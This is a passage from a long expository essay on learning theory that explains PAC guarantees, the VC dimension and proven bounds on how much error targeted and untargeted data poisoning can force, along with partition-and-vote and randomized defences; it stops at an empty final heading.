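# Data poisoning and the VC dimension: why worst-case learning guarantees say little about large neural networks, and what margins can add

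## What are PAC guarantees, the VC dimension and data poisoning?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning system's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained system makes errors that suit the attacker. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a system needs to predict well, offers a way to work out how much damage the attacker can do. Its basic framework dates from the 1970s and 1980s and assumes that nobody has tampered with the data, so this section starts with that case.

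### Learning from honest examples

The simplest setting is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether an email is spam or whether a borrower will repay. An example is a pair of an input x and its correct label y, which is 0 or 1. The training sample consists of n examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D. A learner is an algorithm that turns the sample into a prediction rule. The rule's error on the distribution is the probability that it mislabels a new example from D. This is different from its error on the sample, which a learner can reduce to zero by memorising the examples.

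Memorising does not help with new inputs, and if the labels could follow any pattern, no other method would help either. The theory therefore compares the learner with a fixed set of prediction rules, called the hypothesis class. The class might contain all straight-line boundaries in the plane, or every rule that one network can compute with different weights. The learner may output a rule from outside the class. In the realizable case, some rule in the class makes no errors on D. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the learner only has to come close to the error rate of the best rule in the class. The learner's excess error is its own error rate minus the error rate of that best rule.

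Leslie Valiant gave the standard form of learning guarantee in 1984, after related work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if with probability at least 1 − δ it produces a rule with error at most ε, as *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) states the criterion for the realizable case. The δ is necessary because the sample may by bad luck be very unrepresentative, and the ε because even a good sample will miss some rare inputs.

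### Shattering and the VC dimension

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its class of rules is. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured this flexibility by counting the labellings a class can produce rather than the rules it contains, since even the class of straight lines in a plane contains infinitely many rules. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points with 0s and 1s, it contains a rule that produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If there is no largest set, d is infinite.

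Suppose each rule corresponds to an interval on a line, and labels points inside it 1 and points outside it 0. With two points, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither, so all four labellings are possible. With three points, any interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one, so the labelling 1, 0, 1 is impossible wherever the points lie, and the VC dimension d is 2.

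Half-spaces are the rules that cut space in two with a flat boundary and label one side 1. In the plane the boundary is a straight line. Put three points at the corners of a triangle. Two of the eight labellings give all three corners the same label, and a line that passes to one side of the triangle produces them. In the other six, one corner differs from the other two, and a line can always slice off a single corner. So half-spaces in the plane shatter these three points. (They do not shatter three points in a row, but the definition only asks for one set that works.)

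Four points always defeat them, and there are two arrangements to check:

- One point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. Label that point 0 and the corners 1. Any line with all three corners on one side has the whole triangle on that side, including the point that was supposed to be on the other.
- The points form a four-cornered figure with no corner pushed inwards. Give each pair of opposite corners the same label, 1 for one pair and 0 for the other. The two diagonals cross, and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line at once.

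So d = 3 in the plane, and d = k + 1 in k dimensions. Half-spaces shatter the set made up of the origin and the k points one unit along each axis. With labels written as +1 and −1, let y₀ be the label wanted at the origin and yᵢ the label wanted on the i-th axis. The rule "take the sign of y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ + y₀/2" gets every label right. Its value is y₀/2 at the origin and yᵢ + y₀/2 at the i-th point, where the y₀/2 is too small to change the sign. Half-spaces can't shatter any set of k + 2 points, because by Radon's theorem any k + 2 points split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, which generalizes the crossing diagonals.

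In these examples d tracks the number of adjustable parameters, but it doesn't always. The rules that label x by the sign of sin(θx) have a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can fit any labelling of suitably chosen points. In the usual neural networks, though, d grows with the number of weights.

### How clean error depends on d and n

In the realizable case, the best achievable expected error under the worst-case distribution is of the order of d/n. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) writes this rate as the smaller of d/n and 1, because the error cannot exceed 1. In the agnostic case, the best achievable excess error is of the order of √(d/n), which falls much more slowly as n grows. For example, half-spaces in ten dimensions have d = 11. Leaving constants aside, 1,100 examples give an error of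 about 1% if a perfect half-space exists, and an excess error of about 10% if none does. Reducing that excess error to 1% takes 110,000 examples. In general, the required sample size is of the order of d/ε in the realizable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case, plus a term for the confidence δ (Zou, 2026, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*).

The square root comes from noise in the labels. If labels are reliable, one example is enough to learn a point's label. With noisy labels, each point is like a biased coin, and it takes thousands of tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time.

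One formula covers both cases and those in between. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives a learner whose excess error is at most a constant times √(L*·d/n) + d/n, again with a term for δ, where L* is the error of the best rule in the class. Setting L* = 0 leaves d/n, and for any fixed L* above zero the square root term dominates as n grows. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constant in the proof is in the hundreds of millions, so the theorem establishes how error scales with d and n but doesn't help predict the error of an actual system.

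### What "distribution-free" buys and costs

All of these rates are distribution-free, meaning that they hold for every D, or in the realizable case for every D that some rule in the class fits perfectly. This is very useful because nobody has to check whether the data are bell-shaped, evenly spread or clustered, which is rarely possible for images or text. The drawback is that each rate has to cover the worst such distribution.

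Lower-bound proofs such as the one in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) use a simple bad distribution over d points that the class shatters. One point has nearly all the probability, and each of the other d − 1 has probability 1/n. A sample of n examples misses any given rare point about 37% of the time. Because the class shatters the set, the labels of the other points carry no information about the missing one, so the learner can only guess its label and is wrong half the time. The expected error is therefore about 0.18 × (d − 1)/n, which is the d/n rate up to a constant.

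If that distribution stays fixed and the learner gets ten times as many examples, the chance of missing a given rare point drops from 37% to about 0.005%, and the error nearly vanishes. The d/n bound falls only by a factor of ten, because it must now cover a different distribution whose rare points are ten times rarer. This is Bousquet and colleagues' main criticism of the PAC model. A learning curve plots a learner's expected error on one distribution against the number of examples, and the PAC rate describes only the upper envelope of all such curves. They argue that real data are rarely worst-case, and cite experiments from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than the theory predicts.

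I would not call this a flaw in the theorems, which are correct and tight.

 They answer a question about the worst case, and someone with a particular dataset may have a different question.

### What a poisoner may do

Everything so far assumes that the training examples are independent draws from D, and a poisoner breaks that assumption. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Three questions matter most for poisoning theory.

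Poisoning attacks differ first in what the attacker can do to the sample. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, distinguish attackers who replace examples, flip labels, add examples or remove them. Replacing is roughly the strongest of these for a given number of changes, since it amounts to removing one example and adding another. Attacks also differ in whether the attacker can use wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, every added example is correctly labelled, so a person checking the data by hand would find nothing to correct. Finally, attacks differ in whether the attacker knows the test input on which the model is to fail. If the attacker knows it, the poisoning is called targeted.

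Knowing the test input makes a clean-label attacker far more powerful. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study an attacker who doesn't know it, but who sees the honest sample and can add any number of correctly labelled points. Any learner that picks a rule from the class consistent with all the data still has expected error of at most about (d/n)·log(n/d). The attacker cannot make the true rule look bad, because every label agrees with it. This bound is at most a logarithmic factor worse than the clean rate, and Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, reports a proof by Mehrotra that for some classes no learner can avoid that factor.

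If the same attacker knows the test input, they can sometimes make the learner get it wrong. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with intervals on the line from 0 to 1. Suppose the true label is 0 everywhere, and the learner predicts 1 on the longest interval that contains no training example. With 1,000 evenly spread examples, the longest gap typically covers less than 1% of the line, so the error is small. But an attacker who wants a mistake at a chosen x can add correctly labelled points in all the other gaps until the gap around x is the longest one left. The learner then gets x wrong, even though its overall error has not gone up. The attack works for every x that is not in the training sample. A more cautious learner, which predicts 1 only on the shortest interval covering the 1s it has seen, is immune to this attack, so the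 choice of learner matters as well as the class.

### Budget and adversarial risk

Average error does not capture this kind of harm. The measure that does depends on the poisoning budget η, the largest fraction of training examples the attacker may replace. With n examples, the attacker can replace at most ηn of them, so if n is below 1/η, the attacker cannot replace any.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes targeted poisoning as a game. The adversary picks a distribution D, and a training sample S and a test example (x, y) are drawn at random from it. The adversary sees both and replaces up to a fraction η of S to produce a poisoned sample S′. The learner trains on S′ without knowing which examples are fake or which input is the target, and wins if the rule it learns labels x correctly.

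For a deterministic learner and a given D, adversarial risk is the probability of losing this game against the best possible attack. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, define it as

Pr( there is an S′ that differs from S in at most ηn examples, such that the rule learned from S′ mislabels x ),

where the probability is over the random draw of S and (x, y). The order matters here. The attacker chooses S′ after seeing x, so different test inputs can call for different poisoned samples. An untargeted attacker has to settle on one S′ for all of them.

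Hanneke and colleagues mention a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get a loan approved. Suppose the bank learns from 10,000 past loans and the applicant, who won't repay, can replace 50 of them, so η = 0.5%. The applicant replaces them with records of people with a similar job, income and debts who all paid on time. The bank's overall accuracy barely changes, but it approves this loan. An adversarial risk of 5% would mean that, on average over honest samples, one application in twenty is open to an attack of this size, while the other nineteen would get the right decision whichever 50 records somebody replaced.

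An application is vulnerable if the bank's rule gets it wrong even without an attack, or if 50 replacements are enough to change the prediction. Adversarial risk is at least the larger of these two probabilities and at most their sum, so a learner needs to be both accurate and stable. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a bank that refuses everybody is completely stable.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that, in the realizable case, the lowest adversarial risk a learner can guarantee across all distributions is proportional to dη. The guarantee therefore weakens as d grows, and for a network with billions of parameters d is so large that the guarantee no longer rules out any amount of error. But such a network learns from one particular distribution, which may well be much easier than the worst case. A bound that took advantage of this would have to rest on a property of the data that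 can be checked, such as a wide margin between the classes.

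## How much error can a targeted poisoner force?

The factor d in the bound of Hanneke and colleagues comes entirely from the attacker's knowledge of the test input. Without that knowledge, an attacker with the same budget can only force an error of order η, whatever the VC dimension. The results below are for the realizable case.

### Attackers who do not know the test input

Learning theorists studied such attackers decades before "data poisoning" became a common term. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) introduced a model now called malicious noise. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability η that an adversary supplies it, and the adversary cannot choose which requests to answer. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and can supply any example they like. The remaining examples are drawn from the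 distribution and labeled correctly.

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1−η) under this noise, for any class that isn't trivially small. With 1% noise the limit is about 1.01%. Their proof uses two situations that the learner cannot tell apart, and the idea is simplest with a single distribution. Suppose two rules disagree only at one input x*, which has probability p. Correctly labelled copies of x* make up a share (1−η)p of the data. The adversary makes every bad example a copy of x* with the wrong label, which adds a share η. If p = η/(1−η), the two shares are equal, and the data look the same whichever rule is true. However much data it has, a learner that must commit to one label for x* is wrong under one of the two rules, and its error is then p.

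In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) gave the adversary more power by letting it see the whole honest sample before choosing which examples to change, on average ηn of them. This adversary is the untargeted counterpart of an attacker who replaces examples. It raises the limit to 2η because it can remove honest evidence while planting false evidence. If x* has probability 2η, the adversary relabels half the copies of x*, and the labels at x* then look like fair coin tosses under either rule.

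A simple learner comes as close to 2η as one likes. It picks the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest training examples:

- The true rule disagrees only with examples that the adversary changed, so at most about ηn of them. The chosen rule does at least as well on the poisoned sample, so it also disagrees with at most ηn.
- Undoing the adversary's changes can add at most another ηn disagreements. The chosen rule therefore mislabels at most 2ηn of the honest examples.
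- If n is large compared with d, every rule in the class has nearly the same error on the honest sample as on the distribution. The chosen rule's true error is then at most 2η plus a small amount.

The VC dimension, d, matters only in the last step, where it determines how much data the learner needs. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a lower bound on that amount for malicious noise. If the noise rate is Δ below the highest rate that permits error ε, a learner needs at least on the order of d/Δ + ε/Δ² examples to reach that error. Ignoring constants, that is about 21,000 examples for d = 11, an error near 1% and a Δ of 0.1%. Raising d to 110 increases the number to about 120,000, but the learner can still reach the same error.

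These limits assume that the learner's rule gives each input a definite label. A rule that labels x* by coin toss is wrong there half the time in both situations, instead of always wrong in one of them. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out exactly how much randomizing helps, settling a question open since 1999. Under malicious noise, the limit halves to η/(2(1−η)). Under nasty noise, it falls from 2η to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed. Again, d affects only the sample size.

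Knowing the test input helps an attacker far more than knowing the training sample, which adds fairly little. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed how to turn any efficient learner with error τ under malicious noise into an efficient learner with error of about τ(1−η) + η under nasty noise, where η is the noise rate and the adversary sees the sample and chooses which examples to corrupt. At a noise rate of 1%, for example, an error of 1% rises to about 2%. This result applies to learners that have to work on every distribution. If the distribution is fixed in advance and the learner must run in polynomial time, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise it can tolerate can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

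### What knowing the target adds

Hanneke and colleagues proved matching bounds in both directions. For every class of VC dimension d there is a learner whose adversarial risk is at most a constant times dη, on every realizable distribution and for every sample of at least 1/η examples. And for every learner there is a realizable distribution on which its adversarial risk is at least dη/32, or at least 1% if dη/32 is larger than that. (Their theorem, as printed, fixes the distribution before the learner. That can't be the intended order, since a learner that ignores the data and always outputs the right rule for that distribution would have no error. The proof gives the order stated here.)

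To see where the d comes from, imagine 100 rare inputs, each with probability η, whose labels are unrelated. An attacker who can falsify a fraction η of the data can spoil the evidence about one or two of them. If the attacker doesn't know the test input, only those one or two are affected. An attacker who does know it can target whichever rare input comes up. Each attack still spoils only one or two inputs, but all 100 are now vulnerable, and their total probability is 100η. A class of VC dimension d shatters some set of d inputs, so their labels are unrelated in this way.

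On honest data, the worst-case error is on the order of d/n. The bound dη is the same expression with 1/η in place of n. So if attackers control 0.01% of the data, a learner with ten million examples has roughly the same worst-case guarantee as one with 10,000 honest examples. Collecting more data doesn't help if attackers still control the same fraction of it.

### The upper bound: partition and vote

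The learner behind the upper bound is simple. Gao and colleagues took the idea from a practical defence by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, and Hanneke and colleagues chose the block size more carefully:

1. Split the sample into 7ηn blocks of about 1/(7η) examples each.
2. Train a separate model on each block, using the same base learner every time.
3. Label a test input x by majority vote.

With ηn replacements, the attacker can alter at most ηn blocks, which is one in seven. This bound still holds after rounding, because there are at least 7k blocks if the attacker can make k whole replacements. The models trained on unaltered blocks are exactly those the honest data would have produced.

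The vote on x is wrong only if at least half the models mislabel x. At most 1/7 of the models come from blocks the attacker touched, so at least 1/2 − 1/7 = 5/14 of the models must come from untouched blocks and mislabel x. An attack on x can therefore succeed only if at least 5/14 of the models trained on the honest sample would mislabel x. This condition depends on the honest sample and x but not on what the attacker does, so it covers every attack, including those designed around x.

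We still need to bound how often a random x meets this condition, which depends on the base learner. Hanneke and colleagues use the one-inclusion graph algorithm, published by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. Given m honest examples, its expected error is at most d/(m+1). The algorithm takes the m training inputs together with the test input and lists every way a rule in the class can label them. The training labels leave either one possible labelling or two that differ only at the test input. If there are two, the algorithm picks one by a tie-breaking scheme that doesn't depend on which of the m+1 inputs is the test input. Because the VC dimension is d, ties can be broken so that each labelling is rejected at most d times. All m+1 inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the test input, and the algorithm rejects the true labelling,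 and so errs, with probability at most d/(m+1).

A block has about 1/(7η) examples, so a model trained on an honest block has expected error at most 7ηd. The average share of honest models that mislabel a random test input is therefore also at most 7ηd. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average a reaches the level c at most a/c of the time. Here c is 5/14, which gives

adversarial risk ≤ 7ηd ÷ (5/14) = 19.6 ηd.

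Hanneke and colleagues don't try to optimize the constant, and their own version of the calculation gives 42ηd. Independent blocks don't justify a much sharper bound than Markov's inequality, because all the models face the same test input. If that input is hard, many of them may fail on it together, even if more models are added.

With kηn blocks instead of 7ηn, the same argument gives a bound of 2k²/(k−2) times ηd, which is smallest at k = 4, where it equals 16ηd.

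Half-spaces in ten dimensions have d = 11. If the attacker controls 100 of a million examples (0.01%) and the data is split into 700 blocks of about 1,428, a model trained on an honest block has an expected error of at most 0.77%. The attacker can corrupt 100 votes but needs 350 wrong votes, so 250 honest models must also be wrong. By Markov's inequality, that happens for at most 2.2% of test inputs. The table shows how the guarantee changes with the number of blocks.

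| Blocks | Examples per block | Share of blocks the attacker can touch | Error bound for one honest model | Bound on adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 50% | 0.22% | none |
| 250 | 4,000 | 40% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 400 | 2,500 | 25% | 0.44% | 1.8% |
| 700 | 1,428 | 14% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 11% | 22% |

For comparison, a single model trained on all one million examples would have an expected error of at most 0.0011% if nobody tampered with them. An untargeted attacker with the same budget could force even the best learner to have an error of about 0.02%.

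The table also shows a tradeoff between accuracy and stability, both of which are required for low adversarial risk. Larger blocks make the models more accurate, but they also produce fewer votes, so the attacker needs to overturn fewer of them. Learning theorists had long used a milder kind of stability, which concerns whether a prediction changes when a fresh random example replaces one training example. Hanneke and colleagues call the kind needed here prediction stability. It is much more demanding because the attacker knows x when choosing which examples to replace and what to replace them with.

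Voting makes the learner robust, since the base learner alone can be very fragile. Larsen and colleagues constructed a case with d = 1 in which an attacker adds as many correctly labelled examples as there are honest ones and drives the one-inclusion graph algorithm's expected error up to 25%, even without knowing the test input. This fragility matters little in partition and vote, because the proof already treats every block the attacker touches as lost. The proof uses only the base learner's error when trained on an honest block, so a base learner with error below d/m on the actual distribution gets a better bound. The vote count also gives a certificate for each prediction.

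### The lower bound: a distribution with many rare inputs

To show that no other learner can avoid the factor d, Hanneke and colleagues construct a distribution much like the one behind the d/n bound for honest data. They take d inputs that the class shatters, give each of d − 1 of them probability η/2, and put the remaining probability on the last one. They then choose the labels by fair coin tosses. Since the class shatters these inputs, every labeling the tosses can produce is realizable.

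With probability η(d−1)/2, the test input x is one of the rare inputs. When it is, the sample contains ηn/2 copies of it on average, and by Markov's inequality it contains no more than ηn copies at least half the time. In those cases the attacker can change every copy. So with probability at least η(d−1)/4, the attacker controls all the information about x in the training data.

The simplest attack is to erase x by replacing its copies with copies of the common input. The learner then has to guess the label of x, as it does when an honest sample misses x. Hanneke and colleagues relabel the copies instead. Within its budget, the attacker can produce either a sample in which every copy of x has label 0 or one in which every copy has label 1. If the learner makes the same prediction for x from both samples, it is wrong with probability 1/2, since the true label is a coin toss. If its predictions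 differ, the attacker uses whichever sample leads to the mistake, and the learner is always wrong.

Either way the attacker wins at least half of these cases, so a deterministic learner has adversarial risk of at least η(d−1)/8, averaged over the coin tosses. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, and that labelling gives the distribution in the theorem. Covering learners that use randomness the attacker can't see loses another factor of two, which gives η(d−1)/16. This is at least ηd/32 when d is 2 or more. For d = 1 the same proof works with two inputs, as long as the class contains two rules that agree on one input and disagree on the other, which is true of every class with at least three rules.

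An untargeted attacker can force much less error on the same distribution. To mislead a learner that predicts the majority label at each input, the attacker must relabel just over half the copies of an input, or about ηn/4 examples for each rare input. The budget therefore covers about four rare inputs, with a total probability of 2η, which is the nasty-noise limit. A targeted attacker can mislead the learner on whichever of the d − 1 rare inputs is the target.

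The constants 1/32 and 42 are far apart, and Hanneke and colleagues list closing the gap as an open problem. Much of the gap comes from keeping the proofs simple. In a large sample, the number of copies of each rare input hardly varies, so each rare input can have a probability just under 2η. When x is a rare input, the attacker relabels copies of x until half are 0 and half are 1. This takes at most ηn changes and produces the same sample whichever label is true. The learner is then wrong half the time on inputs whose total probability is almost 2η(d−1), so its risk is close to η(d−1). The upper bound of 16ηd is about 16 times larger. In the example with d = 11 and η = 0.01%, the best possible guarantee is between roughly 0.1% and 1.8%.

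This version of the argument works until the rare inputs account for all the probability, when dη is about 1/2. The adversarial risk is then about 50%, and no learner is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss on every distribution. For half-spaces in ten dimensions, an attacker needs to control about 5% of the data to reach this point.

### Budgets that shrink as the data grow

An attacker's share of the data may shrink as the dataset grows. Someone who can plant 100 fake loan records may be unable to plant 1,000 at a bank with ten times as many customers. If the attacker can replace b of n examples, then η = b/n and the bound becomes a constant times db/n, which goes to zero if b grows more slowly than n.

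Gao and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that learning is still possible in this situation, though without the exact rate. They use about √(bn) blocks of √(n/b) examples each. As n grows, the blocks get larger and the share of them that the attacker can touch, √(b/n), gets smaller. Both sources of error vanish, so any class that is learnable from honest data stays learnable under attack. But when the attacker's share of the examples is fixed, these blocks are too small, and the Markov argument gives a bound of roughly 2d√η. For b = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the guarantee is 22% instead of about 2%, as the last row of the table above shows.

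Gao and colleagues also deal with a practical problem that Hanneke and colleagues' definition leaves out. If an example's position in the file determines its block, an attacker who can reorder the file can alter every block without replacing anything. Gao and colleagues instead use a hash function to assign each example to a block by its content, with a counter to spread duplicates over different blocks, so changing one example can't move the others.

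Gao and colleagues show that if the attacker can't predict the learner's random choices, the learner doesn't need to vote. It can instead train one model on a small random subset of the data, which will probably contain no poisoned examples. One advantage is that the final model can be an ordinary member of the class, but for a fixed poisoned share η this method is less effective than voting. A subset of s examples contains a poisoned one with probability at most sη, and a model trained on s honest examples has an error of about d/s. The sum of these two terms is smallest when s = √(d/η), where it equals 2√(dη). With d = 11 and η = 0.01%, the best subset has about 330 examples and the guaranteed error bound is 6.6%.

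Gao and colleagues prove a negative result that at first seems to contradict the dη bound. If the attacker controls any fixed share of the data, however small, then every learner that can learn half-spaces from honest data has an adversarial risk close to 100% on some distribution, given enough data. Yet partition and vote keeps the risk for half-spaces in three dimensions below about 60η.

Their example consists of two circles in three-dimensional space, one directly above the other, with the origin halfway between them. Points on the upper circle have label 1 and points on the lower circle have label 0. To make the learner mislabel a point x on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around x and on the arc directly opposite it through the origin. Together the two arcs account for two thirds of the attacker's budget. A half-space still fits all the labels after the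 flips, and its boundary is a tilted plane that cuts off both arcs. The learner therefore receives what could be an honest sample from a different distribution. A learner accurate enough to learn that distribution in detail learns the tilted plane and gets x wrong. The same attack works around every point on both circles.

The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues' theorem is about learners whose error on honest data goes to zero as n grows, and partition and vote with a fixed η isn't one of them. Its blocks stay at 1/(7η) examples however much data it has, so its error isn't guaranteed to fall below about dη. The circle example shows why some limit like this is necessary. A learner that picks up every real pattern supported by one example in 10,000 will also pick up a fake one of the same size. To resist an attacker with a budget η, a learner has to ignore some patterns that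 occur in less than a fraction η of the data, and some of those will be real.

### When the learner must output a single half-space

A majority vote of half-spaces usually isn't a half-space. This can be a problem for a bank that wants a single scorecard it can explain to customers, or for anyone who doesn't want to run hundreds of models for every prediction. Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner that always outputs one half-space can also resist targeted poisoning, but their bound on its error is 20ηd³ instead of a multiple of ηd.

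The learner again trains a model on each block, then looks for one half-space that agrees with the vote wherever the vote is lopsided enough. Such a half-space always exists if "lopsided enough" means that fewer than one model in d dissents. Roughly, this is because if no half-space can produce a labelling, then none can produce it on some small group of the points, about as many as the VC dimension. But if very few models dissent at each point in that group, at least one model agrees with the majority at all of them, so a half-space does produce those labels.

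This requirement adds a factor of d to the bound in two places. First, the attacker now needs to corrupt only a small minority of the votes, so the learner uses 5dηn blocks of 1/(5dη) examples each. A model trained on so little data has an error of up to 5d²η. Second, the proof needs fewer than 1/(4d) of the uncorrupted models to be wrong on an example, and Markov's inequality then multiplies the error bound by 4d, which gives 20ηd³. For d = 11 and η = 0.01%, this bound is 266%, which is vacuous, while the bound for voting is 2%. A 2% guarantee for a single half-space would require the attacker to control less than about one example in 1.3 million.

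This does not prove that a single half-space is that much worse, because the best lower bound is still linear in d. Hanneke and colleagues leave the correct dependence open.

A single half-space can do far better on a well-behaved distribution. Gao and colleagues studied half-spaces with a boundary through the origin when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions, where the VC dimension is k. Their learner picks a half-space with the fewest disagreements with the data. Suppose x lies at an angle θ from the true boundary. Any half-space that mislabels x must disagree with the true one on at least a fraction θ/π of the sphere. Replacing one example can add at most one disagreement for the true half-space and remove at most one for the false half-space, so the attacker needs to replace at least a fraction θ/(2π) of the data. In a large sample, only inputs within an angle of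 2πη of the boundary are vulnerable.

That band contains at most about 5η√k of the sphere. With k = 11 and η = 0.01%, the adversarial risk is at most about 0.17%, less than a tenth of the distribution-free bound for voting. The √k appears because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator, so even a thin band around the boundary contains many inputs. This dependence on √k is unavoidable for learners that output a half-space. Gao and colleagues show that, for any such learner that works on honest data and has a large enough sample, flipping a fraction 20/√k of the labels makes at least 99% of inputs vulnerable. In a million dimensions, that is 2% of the labels.

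## Does the VC dimension still matter when no rule fits the data perfectly?

The VC dimension still matters in the agnostic case, where no rule fits the data perfectly, and small poisoning budgets do more damage than in the realizable case. The best possible guarantee against a targeted attacker is an excess error of order √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with dη in the realizable case. Excess error here means the probability that the attacker wins minus OPT, the error of the best rule in the class on honest data. For half-spaces in ten dimensions (d = 11) and an attacker who controls 0.01% of the data, √(dη) is 3.3% and dη is 0.11%. As in the realizable case, the rate is the same as for honest data, with n replaced by 1/η. A learner has to make some of its choices at random to reach the square-root rate.

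### Guessing a poisoned coin

Hanneke and colleagues study the simplest agnostic problem, in which all inputs look the same. For example, a bank's loan applicants might be identical on paper, though some repay and others don't. Predicting whether the next applicant will repay is then like guessing a coin toss. The attacker picks the coin's probability of heads, p. After seeing n past tosses and the next one, the attacker may alter up to ηn of the past tosses. The learner sees the result and guesses the next toss. A learner that knew p would always guess the likelier side and be wrong with probability OPT = min(p, 1 − p).

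The obvious learner guesses whichever side has come up more often. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads falls within 1,000 of half a million about 95% of the time. An attacker who can alter 1,000 tosses (0.1%) can therefore reverse the majority in about 95% of samples. The attacker only needs to do this when the majority matches the next toss, because otherwise the learner's guess is already wrong. As a result, the learner is wrong about 98% of the time, although OPT is 50%.

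Every other deterministic learner has the same weakness. Let α(p) be the probability that the learner guesses heads after honest tosses of a coin with bias p. A sensible learner has α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1, since otherwise it is always wrong about a coin that always lands the same way. Because α is a polynomial in p, it equals 1/2 at some bias q. Both guesses are equally likely with that coin, and a theorem of Michel Talagrand implies that nearly every sample is then within about √(n ln 2n) changes of one that leads to the opposite guess. For a million tosses that is about 3,800 changes, or 0.38%. The attacker can therefore make the guess differ from the next toss almost every time, so the error is close to 100% while OPT is at most 50%. This means that no deterministic learner can guarantee an error below about 2·OPT. More data makes the attack easier, because the share of tosses the attacker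 must alter shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

The coin game puts all the probability on one input, so that input recurs throughout the training data. Blanc points out that the lower bound for deterministic rules under untargeted noise also depends on such a "heavy" input. Without one, random rounding turns a randomized rule into a deterministic rule with similar error. If this carries over to targeted attacks, the limit matters more for loan records with a few coarse fields than for photographs, which rarely repeat exactly.

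### What a deterministic learner can guarantee

Hanneke and colleagues also prove that a deterministic learner can keep its adversarial risk below a constant times OPT plus a term of order dη. The learner again uses partition and vote, with a base learner whose expected error from m unpoisoned examples is at most C(OPT + d/m) for some constant C. After the vote, the bound on adversarial risk is 6C·OPT + 42C·dη.

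This bound is useful only when OPT is small. C is at least 1, so if the best rule is wrong on 9% of inputs, the bound is at least 54%, which is worse than random guessing. The factor of 6 comes from generous rounding. The more careful count from the previous section reduces it to 2.8, and using more, smaller blocks brings it towards 2 but makes the dη term larger. Hanneke and colleagues leave open what the best possible factor is and whether randomizing would remove it.

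### Why randomizing helps

Chornomaz and colleagues answered the second question in June 2025. Applied to the coin, their idea is to pick 1,001 tosses at random and take the majority of those, instead of counting all million. If the attacker has altered 0.1% of the tosses, the learner picks about one altered toss on average. That toss changes the vote only if the other 1,000 split evenly, which happens about 2.5% of the time. The attack that made the full majority wrong 98% of the time now raises the error on a fair coin from 50% to about 52.5%.

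The learner loses some accuracy by ignoring most of the data. But it is likely to misjudge a coin only when the coin is nearly fair, and a wrong guess then adds little error. The excess error is at most about half a percentage point here. In general, a subsample of about 1/η tosses gives an excess error of order √η.

No learner can improve on that order. Suppose η = 0.01%, so √η = 1%. A learner that does well on honest data must mostly guess tails when p is 49% and mostly guess heads when p is 51%. Its probability of guessing heads therefore rises from near 0 to near 1 as p crosses that range, which contains 100 steps of 0.02 percentage points. On at least one step, the probability must rise by about one percentage point. The attacker chooses a coin whose p is in the middle of that step. If the next toss is heads, the attacker alters 0.01% of the past tosses to make the coin look like one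 at the bottom of the step. If the next toss is tails, the attacker makes it look like one at the top. The excess error is half the rise, or about 0.5%. A deterministic learner does so badly because nearly all of its rise happens within a very narrow range of p, whereas a randomized learner can spread the rise out.

### From one coin to d coins

With d shattered inputs, each can have its own coin. If the inputs are equally likely, each appears about n/d times in a sample of size n. The attacker can use all ηn alterations on the target's tosses, changing a fraction dη of them. Replacing η with dη in the one-coin result gives √(dη).

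This argument has a gap, because the attacker must fix all d biases before the sample is drawn. If the biases followed a pattern, the learner could work out one coin's bias from the others. Chornomaz and colleagues close the gap by drawing each bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner. Half the time, the bias is one of several evenly spaced values near 1/2, where the attack exploits any learner whose guesses respond to the data. Otherwise, it is one of two values slightly further from 1/2, where a learner that doesn't respond to the data does badly even without an attack.

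These coins are all nearly fair, so OPT is close to 50%. If most inputs have reliable labels, the same argument gives a weaker bound. Putting the coins on inputs with a total probability of 2·OPT forces an excess error of order √(OPT·dη), provided OPT is larger than dη. With OPT = 1%, this bound is about 0.3% in the running example, ignoring constants. The upper bound of Chornomaz and colleagues is the same for every OPT, so it doesn't show whether a learner can do better when labels are cleaner.

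### A learner for any class

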